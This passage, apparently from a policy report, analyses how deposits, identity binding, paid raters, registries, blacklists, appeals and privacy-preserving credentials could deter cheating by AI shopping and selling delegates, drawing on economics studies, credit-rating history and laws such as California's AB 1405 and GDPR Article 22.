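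Deposits may also lower the quality of honest work. In Gatta and colleagues' model, agents that would never cheat put in no more effort when the required deposit rises, and may put in less. Each extra order requires a larger deposit and so brings less profit, which gives agents less reason to win orders through good service. The marketplace can reduce this effect by paying interest on deposits.

Someone also has to decide when a participant forfeits a deposit. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees to deposits because fees don't require a judge. The party holding the deposits can also cheat. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, an illegal online market, disappeared with an estimated $12 million in bitcoin they were holding for their users.

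### Keeping a damaged name

A cheat doesn't always need a new name. If it keeps its old one, its reputation level falls but it keeps its depth of record. Suppose an agent's level and depth are both 0.9, and the latest feedback counts for 10 percent of its level. One betrayal with the worst possible feedback lowers its level to 0.81 but leaves its depth at about 0.9, so its volume falls only from 0.9 to about 0.86. Starting again under a new name would reduce its volume to 0.01.

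Gatta and colleagues show that, for the same expectations about future earnings, an agent that can keep most of its reputation has more reason to cheat than one that must start again. When they solved the full model, forcing cheats to start again generally narrowed the range of reputations at which cheating was the best choice.

An average rating is a weak punishment for a well-established agent, since one serious fraud barely changes an average over thousands of good sales. A marketplace can give proven fraud much more weight. But if that makes the old name worth less to the cheat than a new one, after subtracting the expense and effort of switching, the cheat will switch. The harshest punishment that reputation can impose therefore depends on how badly the market treats newcomers.

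### Evidence from markets with cheap re-entry

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time. A seller's sales grew by about 5 percent a week on average before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8 percent a week afterwards. Further negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first one but had much less effect on sales.

Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave. Sellers also received more negative ratings just before leaving than they did on average over their time on eBay. This would be expected if some sellers cheat their last customers because they no longer need a good name. But sellers may also leave because they are getting bad ratings, for instance after a supplier lets them down. The ratings alone don't distinguish these explanations or show how many sellers came back under another name. An earlier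 version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004), raises re-entry only as a possibility.

That version also describes how someone who plans to sell can easily build a record by first collecting good feedback as a buyer, which mostly requires paying on time. A register for delegates should therefore keep an agent's buying and selling records separate.

Cryptocurrency tokens come closer to the case where resetting is free. Federico Cernera and colleagues reported in 2023 that about 60 percent of the tokens they studied on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain were active for less than a day. About 1 percent of addresses had created more than a fifth of all tokens, many of them disposable tokens for quick frauds in which the creator attracts buyers and then withdraws the money. These creators never built a reputation, much like the agents in the model that cheat under one new name after another. But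 people often buy new tokens as a gamble, and customers who want a working pump would probably be more careful.

### Tying names to people and firms

Tying an agent to a legally identified person or firm makes starting again harder, because victims can sue whoever is behind the new name and marketplaces can exclude them. Legal liability can work like a stake, without tying up the business's money in advance. In the example, it would replace the 36 percent stake only if courts ordered full repayment after about seven betrayals in ten. That may be realistic for the sale of a house, but hardly anyone will sue over an extra $2 for a pump.

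Owners can also discard a company to escape its reputation. They sometimes close an indebted company and carry on the same business through a new one, a practice called phoenixing. A 2018 report for Australian government agencies estimated that illegal phoenixing cost between A$2.9 billion and A$5.1 billion a year. Australia has since required every company director to have an identification number, which the director applies for once and keeps for life, even after changing companies. This is close to Friedman and Resnick's once-only name, except that the government knows whom each number belongs to. A register of AI delegates that identified only the companies behind them would let owners escape a bad record in the same way, so it should also record who controls each company.

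Once-only names with a disguised key hide the owner's identity even from the intermediary, so a cheated buyer can damage the name's reputation but can't use the scheme to find the owner and sue. Identity binding through an intermediary that knows the owner would let the buyer do both, but everyone would have to trust the intermediary to keep the owner's identity secret. The credentials that connect agents to their principals could support this kind of identity binding.

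Principals differ in what they can give up, so a marketplace could let newcomers choose among several entry requirements. A bakery without spare cash could prove who owns it, a buyer who wants privacy could leave a deposit, and anyone unwilling to do either could start with small deals. But an exploiter will pick whichever option is easiest for it, so each one has to be strict enough to deter cheating by itself.

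## Rating bodies and registries and who pays them

If a marketplace lets newcomers choose between proving who owns them, leaving a deposit and starting small, an organization has to check the documents, hold the deposits and keep the records. That organization needs an income, and whoever provides it may be able to influence the records.

### Why strangers use a central record

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, ask why medieval merchants had judges who couldn't force anyone to pay. Their model draws on the Champagne fairs, where merchants from across Europe traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. As in the donation game, traders who rarely meet stay honest only if news of their conduct reaches later partners. A trader could find and question a partner's former partners, but in a large market this takes too much effort. A judge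 who keeps a single record makes the search unnecessary.

Each round of trade goes like this:

1. Both traders pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade honestly if both have checked and neither has one. Otherwise they don't do business.
3. A trader who was cheated can complain, but only if it paid for the check beforehand.
4. The judge investigates and orders the cheat to compensate the victim.
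5. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records this, and later traders refuse to deal with it.

Suppose an honest trade earns each side $10, cheating earns $20, and checking a trader's record costs $1. Traders value each round at 90 percent of the one before, so a clean record is worth (10 − 1) × 0.9 / 0.1 = $81. A judgment over $10 wipes out the extra profit from cheating, and a cheat will pay up to $81 to stay in business. The judgment must also cover the victim's cost of complaining. If that cost is $15, any judgment between $15 and $81 deters cheating without police to enforce it.

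Checking a partner mostly protects strangers, so each trader would rather leave it to others, which weakens many reputation systems. Under the third rule, a trader who skips the check loses the right to complain, and its partner won't deal with it. Compensation similarly gives victims a reason to report.

The judge in this model always learns the truth, which would be hard with a false claim about a lowest price. Historians also dispute that private judges enforced contracts at the fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public authorities did. As with the Maghribi traders, this objection doesn't undermine the model's logic, but it makes the fairs poor evidence that a private registry can work without the state.

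### A judge who takes bribes

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who threatens to invent an unpaid judgment unless an honest trader pays a bribe. In their equilibrium, traders expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand in every later round. A trader who refuses loses this round's $9 but keeps a future worth $81. A trader who pays has no profitable future left, so its best option is to cheat its next partner for $20, which leaves less than $19 after the fee and the bribe. Traders therefore refuse, and the judge loses a fee and gains nothing. Refusing is the better choice even if nobody else hears about the threat, but only if the victim has plenty of future business, so somebody selling one house might well pay.

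The judge is harder to discipline when a cheat offers the bribe to hide an unpaid judgment. The cheat could take $20 from its next partner and, after paying the $1 fee, offer the judge up to $19. An honest judge would earn at most the two $1 fees from that trade. Both the cheat and the judge gain from the bribe, and the next victim doesn't know about it. Milgrom and colleagues consider this the hardest kind of corruption to prevent and don't solve it.

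A rating body that charges the firms it rates faces a similar temptation without anyone having to break the law.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. For decades they sold their grades to investors, but in the early 1970s they began to charge the borrowers, known as issuers. Lawrence White suggested in a 2010 history that one reason may have been the photocopier, which let investors share the agencies' manuals without buying them.

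Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so researchers can compare their grades from the years when only Moody's did so. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie reported in 2012 that Standard & Poor's gave lower grades than Moody's to the same bonds during those years. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its grades rose to match, but only for bonds expected to bring higher fees or with weaker credit, where the agency had most to gain from pleasing the issuer. The comparison doesn't show which grades were more accurate, but this pattern is hard to explain without the fees.

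Providers can also distort grades when every rater is honest. They can consult several raters and publish only the best result, which is called *ratings shopping*. Suppose each rater has a 20 percent chance of passing an exploitative delegate by mistake. If the provider consults three raters independently, its chance of getting at least one pass rises to 49 percent (1 − 0.8³).

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models credit raters that are paid by the issuers they grade. An issuer sees a proposed grade and pays only if it wants the grade published. The rater inflates the grade if the fee is larger than the damage it expects to its reputation. Inflation is more likely when many investors take grades at face value. Competition between raters can make matters worse, because it gives the issuer more grades to choose from.

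Buyers' delegates could easily become the trusting investors of this model. If a delegate accepts any seller with a grade above some threshold without checking who paid for the grade, sellers have a good reason to shop for a favorable one.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that a different payment system can improve ratings comes from Gujarat, in western India. The state requires its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with the regulator on 473 of these plants.

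Under the existing system, a plant chose its auditor and paid them about $480 on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. Independent teams later repeated some of them. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the independent teams found that 59 percent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

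For about half the plants, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, a procedure they call back-checking.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of auditors about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

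Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from picking better auditors.

In response, the plants' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off water or power, for extreme cases. It had done this to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Similarly, more honest ratings of delegates would improve conduct only if counterparts or marketplaces acted on them.

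Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The changes also support each other. If an auditor can earn a $500 bribe for a false report and has a 20 percent chance of a back-check, getting caught must cost it more than $2,500 to deter it. A plant that could choose its auditor would look for one willing to take that risk.

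A marketplace could copy most of this design for testing AI delegates by charging every provider the same fee, assigning testers at random and having a second tester repeat one test in five. If a test costs $1,000, the repeats raise the average cost to $1,200. But back-checks would be harder than in Gujarat, because the second tester has to know that it is examining the same configuration, and two honest testers may disagree about whether a remark was misleading.

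### California's register of AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on independent checks of AI, according to CIO Dive. One sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. The other, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the law. The state must open the register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. The law's main rules on independence are:

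- An auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the client.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in its audit.
- Nobody may work on the audit if they held a job at the client within the past year with significant responsibility for its subject.

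Accountants who follow their own profession's standards count as meeting these rules. The law also protects auditors' employees who report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

The client still chooses and pays the auditor. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit is not by itself a conflict of interest. The auditor must give its report to the client but does not have to publish it. Earlier drafts of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but in the final version the ban ends when the person stops working on the audit.

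Auditors in Gujarat's old system filed false reports despite similar safeguards. They needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. California's state agency can adopt further standards, and back-checks would be an obvious candidate.

The law covers only audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary rating of how fairly a delegate bargains would probably fall outside it. That could change if California adopts rules on how delegates must treat counterparts. In MLex (2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck describes the two laws as a first step toward requiring audits.

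A public register also needs funding. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate that the version then under discussion would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which would exclude small firms. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover it. Auditors can gain from registration because it makes their work look more credible and keeps out unregistered rivals. BABL AI, which audits AI systems, testified in favour of the 2025 draft.

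### Who could rate delegates

Several kinds of organisation already have some of the information needed to rate delegates. Their incentives differ:

| Possible rater | Who pays it | What it gains from leniency | What it gains from exclusion | Does it compete with those it rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Mostly sellers, through commissions and advertising | More sales | Customers for its own delegate | Often |
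| Payment network | Merchants and banks, on each payment | More payments | Protection from other ways to pay | Sometimes |
| Model provider | The principals who use its models | Customers who want hard bargainers | Business from discredited rivals | Yes |
| Independent registry | Listed agents, investors or token buyers | More listings | Little, unless entry is valuable | Usually not |
| Auditor | The provider or principal it audits | Repeat business | Little | Only if it also sells AI services |

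A marketplace sees completed sales, refunds and complaints, and it loses buyers if it lets cheats stay, but it also earns a commission on dishonest sales. Amazon's dispute with outside shopping agents shows the opposite danger, that a marketplace with its own agent will exclude honest rival agents.

Payment networks see purchases at many shops, and they already penalise merchants' banks when customers dispute too many charges. This gives them a reason to care about cheating that leads to disputes. A lie about the lowest price gives them less reason to care, because a buyer who never discovers it won't dispute the payment.

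A provider can read what its delegates said more easily than anyone else can. But if it publishes how many lies they tell, it will lose customers to a provider that doesn't count them. Its ratings of competitors would be no easier to trust than its ratings of itself.

Digital identity companies also want to fill this role. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* describes a plan by one of them, Indicio, for agents to consult *trust lists*, which are machine-readable lists of issuers whose credentials they should accept. Whoever edits such a list can shut out a competing issuer. Indicio sells credentials, so it has a financial interest in its argument that agents need an identity system separate from the payment networks. It has shown an AI agent verifying a person's credential, but its plan for unfamiliar agents to verify each other is still unproven.

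### How today's registries make money

Most registries help people find agents but don't assess how the agents behave. Goenka and colleagues review several, including the NANDA Index and Agent Name Service, which give agents names that others can look up and authenticate. No one has to approve a registration under ERC-8004, so an agent's owner pays only the blockchain's transaction fee. The official registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, opened in 2025. Listing there is free, and publishers must prove that they control the account or web domain they list under, but the registry doesn't certify what their tools do.

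Commercial registries earn more when the agents they list do more business. Amazon's cloud division added a section for AI agents to its software marketplace in 2025. Under fees introduced in 2024, it takes 3 percent of standard sales of software that runs online. Virtuals Protocol lets people buy tokens linked to individual agents. In 2025 it charged 1 percent on trades, so it earned money when excitement about an agent led people to trade its tokens, whether or not the agent treated anyone fairly.

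TessIndex, proposed by Goenka and colleagues, would both verify what agents can do and let their creators launch and trade tokens tied to those agents. A favourable result could raise a token's price and attract trading. If the operator took a share of those trades, it would profit from approving agents. Separate companies could run the verification and the trading, or the operator could charge the same fee whatever the result.

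Seals of approval for websites show what can go wrong when a registry charges its members and checks little. TRUSTe charged websites for a seal on their privacy practices. Benjamin Edelman found in 2011 that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, presumably because dubious sites had more use for a seal. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it promised. Edelman found no such problem with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, so a scheme that charges its members can still be useful if it rejects enough applicants.

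### Whether raters protect their own names

Defenders of raters who are paid by those they rate usually argue that a grade is worth paying for only if others believe it, so a rater that approves cheats will eventually lose its business. Some evidence supports this. In 2003, Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison tested whether rating agencies delayed downgrades to please issuers, and concluded that concern for reputation influenced the agencies more than the wish to please issuers did.

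How well this works depends partly on how much one client is worth to the rater. Suppose exposure would cost a rater $5 million in future profit, and a client worth $500,000 threatens to leave unless it gets a better grade. The rater gains by giving in only if the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. If the client is worth $3 million, the rater gains whenever that chance is below 60 percent. A few providers supply the models behind many delegates, so a rater of delegates could easily depend on one of them.

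Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit ratings that fit this reasoning. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found a larger gap between their ratings where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, so the agency apparently had the expertise to be accurate but didn't always use it.

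More competition can weaken the defence, because a rater with lower future profits has less to lose. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn reported in 2011 that as the agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted defaults less well.

Concern for reputation also does little to discipline bodies that rate credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use. Investors eventually learn whether a bond defaults, but an approved delegate's lie about its costs may never be discovered.

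Browser makers can discipline raters that are paid by the firms they certify. Many websites pay companies for certificates confirming who controls a web address, and browser makers decide which of these companies to trust. In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest issuers, after finding that it had issued some improperly. Symantec sold the business that year. Google had the evidence to judge the certificates and enough users for its refusal to hurt Symantec's business. A large provider of buyers' delegates could put similar pressure on companies that rate sellers, but if it also sold delegates to sellers, it would have the same conflict of interest as the raters.

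### Other ways to pay

When users pay for ratings, the rater no longer has a financial reason to inflate them. Such a rater can also improve the ratings that others issue. Han Xia found in 2014 that Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to rate the same companies.

It is hard to raise enough money from users. If 2 percent of sellers are exploitative and each costs a buyer $15, a perfect check is worth at most 30 cents. For the loaf of bread, where the loss was 32 cents, it is worth less than a cent. Software might make checks that cheap, but a buyer could still share the result with others, as investors did with photocopied manuals. A registry could hear complaints only from buyers who had paid for a check, as the medieval judge did, but it would then learn who was planning to deal with whom, which creates a privacy problem.

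Users can have biases too. A large buyer that pays most of a registry's bills might want low grades for its suppliers so it can bargain for lower prices.

Requiring clients to pay before the rater reaches a grade is a smaller change. New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to this in 2008. The rater then keeps its fee even if the client dislikes the grade, but the client can still hide the grade and choose another rater next time. Publishing every grade would stop clients from hiding grades, and assigning raters at random would prevent both problems.

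Random assignment requires someone with the power to impose it. In 2010 the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning raters to complex debt products. The commission did the study but did not adopt a system. A large marketplace could require random assignment for every delegate it admits, including its own. An outside body should pick the testers and handle the payments, because otherwise the marketplace could assign the strictest testers to its rivals' delegates.

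An open blockchain registry has no operator who could sell a good record or refuse an honest agent, but somebody has to filter out the fake ratings. A company that does this and sells the scores can still take money from the agents it scores. But rival scorers can work from the same public data, so they can notice when a score leaves out obvious complaints. Public data is little help in finding deception that nobody recorded. To find that, a registry would have to pay for test purchases or access to logs.

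## Blacklists, errors, appeals and privacy

Even a register with honest funding and good evidence will flag some honest delegates. In the earlier example, the test flagged 65 of 1,000 delegates, and 49 of those 65 were innocent.

Suppose one of the 49 works for a pump shop that makes 100 sales a month at a profit of $20 each. The flag drives away half its customers, so the shop loses $1,000 a month. The register also lowers the rating of the model version behind the delegate. If 400 other shops of the same size use that version and each loses 2 percent of its sales, together they lose $16,000 a month.

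Each of those 400 shops loses only $40 a month, which is hardly worth an appeal, and may never find out why its sales fell. The provider has more reason to object, because it loses $1,700 a month if it collects a tenth of its customers' profits. An appeals process open only to the flagged shop would therefore leave out most of the damage. But a provider will also be tempted to contest entries that are true.

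### Credit reports

Credit bureaus have handled disputes about wrong entries for decades. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people several rights:

- A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so and name the bureau.
- People can see their own files.
- They can dispute an entry. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and the company that supplied the entry must check it too.
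- Most bad entries expire.

The notice is especially important for delegates. A shop can't tell whether a buyer's delegate left because it read a flag or because it found a better price, so without the notice the shop wouldn't know there was anything to dispute.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested how accurate credit files are by helping 1,001 randomly chosen people check their reports from the three national bureaus and dispute mistakes. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) gives these results:

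| Result | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found an error that might matter | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Saw their credit score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier, which could mean a cheaper car loan | 52 | 5% |

These shares are only estimates of the true error rate. A bureau may delete a correct entry because the lender fails to confirm it, or keep a wrong one because the lender repeats its mistake.

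The FTC's researchers later interviewed 121 people whose disputes had left at least one entry unchanged. Thirty-seven now accepted the entry, and 84 still thought it was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to give up, most often because the error seemed unimportant. Forty percent of the 121 said the bureau had never told them the result, although they were recalling events from about a year before. A deleted entry reappeared for only 2 of 202 people.

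A delegate could check its record every day and dispute every error, but exploiters could just as easily contest every true complaint. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400 percent after a company launched an AI platform to file them. A register that promises to investigate every dispute might need to charge a small fee and refund it when the dispute succeeds.

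### The list of terminated merchants

Card networks keep a blacklist of businesses. When a bank stops handling card payments for a merchant and has reason to suspect fraud or certain other problems, it must add the merchant to a shared database called MATCH within five days. Other banks must search the database before they accept a new merchant, according to Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025).

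A shop can be blacklisted for too many chargebacks, which are card payments that the customer's bank reverses. The Green Sheet, a trade magazine, gives the threshold as more than 1.5 percent of sales and at least $5,000. A shop that sells 4,000 pumps at $72 would reach it with 70 chargebacks. An honest shop could end up on the list if buyers' delegates keep ordering the wrong size and their principals dispute the payments.

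A listing can include up to five owners, and a search also returns names that sound similar. This helps banks catch owners who return with a new company, but it can also implicate a stranger. The bank that searches must therefore confirm that it has the right merchant.

The merchant appeals first to the bank that listed it, so the bank reviews its own decision. The bank must disclose the reason for the listing, answer questions within seven days and reply to a removal request within 30 days. Mastercard (2025) makes the banks responsible for the accuracy of personal information in MATCH and forwards people's requests to them where appropriate.

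A bank that is unsure whether to list a merchant may find it safer to list. Mastercard can penalise the bank for failing to list a merchant, and may rule against it if another bank later takes that merchant on and brings a case. Mastercard can also penalise banks that leave errors uncorrected or threaten a listing to collect debts, but the merchant bears most of the harm from a wrong listing.

MATCH is formally only a warning, and any bank may still accept a listed merchant. MATCH deletes listings after five years. Before then, according to The Green Sheet, a merchant can usually get off the list only by showing that the listing was a mistake or by fixing a failure to protect card data, so behaving better in other ways is usually not enough.

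### Automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

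A company that only calculates scores might argue that its customers make the actual decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued this after a lender refused a woman a loan. It gave her the score but kept the details of the calculation secret.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected the argument in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision when the lender relies on it heavily. Otherwise nobody could explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU added that people are entitled to an explanation of how their data led to the result. If the company claims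 trade secrecy, an authority or court has to weigh that claim against the person's rights.

A register of delegates could easily end up in SCHUFA's position. For example, it might publish scores and leave the decisions to marketplaces that all automatically refuse any delegate scoring below 60. If the score concerns an identifiable person and the refusal is serious enough, the register would probably have to comply with Article 22. Being unable to rent a flat would probably be serious enough, unlike being unable to buy a loaf of bread.

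### Who has these rights

A delegate has no legal rights of its own, so protection depends on whom it acts for and how closely the record is tied to them.

| Protection | Delegate of a private person | Delegate of a company | Other users of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Possibly, if businesses use the record to judge the person | No, because the Act protects individuals | No |
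| GDPR, including Article 22 | Yes, if the record concerns an identifiable person | Only for data about individuals, such as a named owner | Unclear, even if they are people |
| MATCH rules | Not for buyers | Reasons and a reply, if the company takes cards | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Reasons and a complaint process if a platform suspends the account under its rules | The same | Only if the platform suspends their accounts too |
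| Defamation law | Yes, for a false statement that harms the person's reputation | Yes | Rarely, because the statement isn't about them |

The Digital Services Act bars large platforms from leaving complaints entirely to software. But the Act doesn't cover a buyer's delegate that reads a bad score and goes elsewhere. Correcting an individual record also wouldn't help against companies that refuse all outside agents, as United does.

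The other users of a model are in the weakest position. A register could protect them through its rules, for example by lowering a model version's rating only after several unrelated principals complain.

### What a record reveals about a principal

The more a register records about a delegate, the more it can reveal about the person the delegate represents. Suppose the homeowner's delegate buys a pump, a blood-glucose monitor and a flight to a city with a well-known clinic. If the delegate uses the same key each time, the three sellers can combine their records and guess that she has diabetes and is travelling for treatment. A single delivery address is enough to identify her, even if the key doesn't include her name.

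A central list has a similar problem. If every seller checks her delegate against the list before each sale, the operator learns where she shops even though it sold her nothing. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports the same objection from Indicio, which sells an alternative. Indicio adds that the operator can charge for every check, and that an outage would stop her delegate from dealing with anyone.

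Sellers can avoid individual queries by downloading the whole list. Bitstring Status List, a web standard from 2025, packs the status of at least 131,072 credentials into one file, one bit each, so the publisher can't tell which credential a seller is checking. But the seller needs to know the credential's position in the file, and two sellers that compare positions can recognise the same customer.

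Permissions can also expose bargaining limits. If the homeowner's mandate shows the pump shop that she would have paid up to $80, the shop may ask for more than $72 next time. Appeals carry the same risk. A bakery accused of lying about its lowest price can clear itself most convincingly by revealing the real figure to a reviewer, who would have to keep it from customers.

### Proving good standing without showing a history

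Selective disclosure lets the homeowner's delegate show that a bank has checked her identity without revealing her name. In simple versions, however, the bank's signature is the same every time, so two shops can match it even if she hides every entry. The bank can prevent this by issuing a batch of single-use credentials or by using a type of signature that the holder can disguise differently each time.

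With *per-site pseudonyms*, the delegate uses a secret number and the shop's address to compute a different name for each shop. A shop recognises the delegate when it returns, but two shops can't tell that they have the same customer. The delegate must prove that it derived the name from a registered secret, because otherwise it could invent a new name for every visit.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could show that $72 is within the homeowner's limit without disclosing the limit. The delegate should give this proof only for a price the shop has already signed. Otherwise, the shop could narrow down the limit by asking about $75, $80 and $85 until the proof fails.

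Patrick Tsang and colleagues used such proofs in 2007 to block anonymous users who misbehave. For delegates, their method would work like this:

1. A register gives each principal one credential, tied to a secret number that the register never sees.
2. At each deal, the delegate combines the secret with a new random number to make a ticket, and leaves the ticket with the counterpart. Nobody else can tell which tickets belong together.
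3. A counterpart that the delegate cheats puts its ticket on a public blacklist.
4. At the next deal, the delegate proves that it has a valid credential and that its secret produced none of the tickets on the blacklist.

The counterpart learns only that the delegate isn't on the blacklist. The work of proving this grows with the length of the list, because the proof has to rule out every ticket on it. A wrongly listed delegate can find its own ticket and appeal, and it has to reveal itself only for the deal tied to that ticket.

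Each of these methods also hides something from people who are looking for abuse:

| Method | What it hides | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | Names, addresses and other details the deal doesn't need | Suing the principal without help from whoever knows the name |
| Per-site pseudonyms | That one delegate visited several shops | Noticing small harms spread over many shops |
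| Proof of good standing | Everything except the absence of a blacklisted ticket | Spotting suspicious patterns, or checking whether the list treats delegates fairly |

Per-site pseudonyms would keep shops from combining their evidence about an exploiter. Suppose 1 percent of an honest delegate's deals lead to a complaint, and an exploiter makes 100 deals with each of 20 shops and gets two complaints from each. An honest delegate would get two or more complaints in 100 deals about 26 percent of the time, so no single shop has much reason for suspicion. Together, the shops have 40 complaints in 2,000 deals. An honest delegate would get 40 or more less than once in 10,000 times.

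Newer cryptography can recover some of it. In a 2012 design by Man Ho Au, Apu Kapadia and Willy Susilo, sites score each visit, and users prove that their total is high enough without revealing which visits were theirs. The exploiter above might fail such a test even if no shop knew about the others. But the designers have to choose in advance what to count, whereas an investigator with the full records can look for a pattern that nobody expected.

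### When a register should forget

Records can also lose their effect by expiring. The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports* forbids credit bureaus from reporting a bankruptcy after ten years. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (Musto, 2004) uses this rule to study what happens when lenders can no longer see a true but damaging fact. The removal date depends on the calendar, so a sudden change at that point is unlikely to come from a change in the person's circumstances.

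The removal helped people whose other records were good. Those whose credit scores had ranked just below the middle of the general population moved ahead of another 19 percent of people on average, and their card limits grew by about $1,800. People with poor records gained little.

The improvement did not last. About 18 months after the bankruptcies were removed from the files, borrowers' scores were lower than their pre-removal scores would have predicted. Borrowers also had more debt and missed more payments than predicted. Musto concludes that hiding the bankruptcies led to too much lending. However, the comparison group had no bankruptcies on file, so lasting differences between the groups may explain part of the decline.

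A later study, *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, also found that people borrowed more once the bankruptcy flag was removed, but it found no effect on their employment or earnings. The hidden bankruptcies still predicted trouble with credit, but not how people did at work. A record that is informative for one purpose can therefore be useless for another. A register should list a delegate's late deliveries separately from its lies, so that buyers don't mistake a slow seller for a dishonest one.

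Musto suggests that expiry may lead people to handle credit carefully while they wait for a clean file, but may also make them more willing to declare bankruptcy in the first place. Expiry also lets an exploiter whitewash its record after a waiting period.

The waiting period has to be long enough to deter exploitation. In the earlier example, exploiting raised the chance of a flag from 5 to 80 percent. If a flag costs a shop $1,000 a month, each month it lasts adds $750 to the expected cost of exploiting. Deterring a $6,000 fraud then takes a flag of more than eight months, and deterring a $60,000 fraud takes one of almost seven years. An innocent shop that is flagged also loses $1,000 a month, or $8,000 over eight months.

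A flag on a principal could reasonably last for years, but a model version may be out of use within months. Time should count toward a flag's expiry only while the delegate is trading. Otherwise an exploiter with several names could leave a flagged one idle until the flag expired and trade under the others.

New evidence can justify removing a flag sooner. In the example, about a quarter of the flagged delegates are exploitative. If those delegates conceal a leak in 30 percent of test purchases, a flagged delegate that passes ten tests has only about a 1 percent chance of being exploitative. Removing flags on this evidence would help both reformed and wrongly flagged delegates, but testing has to continue afterwards because an exploiter may behave well until the flag is gone.

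Removing old records also requires control over copies of them. In a second ruling on the same day as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that credit bureaus may not keep data on discharged debts for longer than the public insolvency register they took it from. The German register kept such data for six months, but SCHUFA had kept it for three years. Ratings on a blockchain remain readable indefinitely, so they expire only if every scoring service chooses to ignore old entries.

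### Comparing the safeguards

Every safeguard for wrongly flagged delegates can also help exploiters:

| Safeguard | What an innocent delegate gains | What an exploiter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Graded limits | It keeps part of its business | Cheat below the limit |
| Reasons for a flag | It knows what to contest | Learn which tricks get noticed |
| Time limits | The flag ends even if the appeal fails | Wait, or trade under another name |
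| Human review | Someone can consider an unusual explanation | Swamp the reviewers with appeals |
| Liability for false reports | Fewer false accusations, and sometimes compensation | Threaten honest critics with lawsuits |

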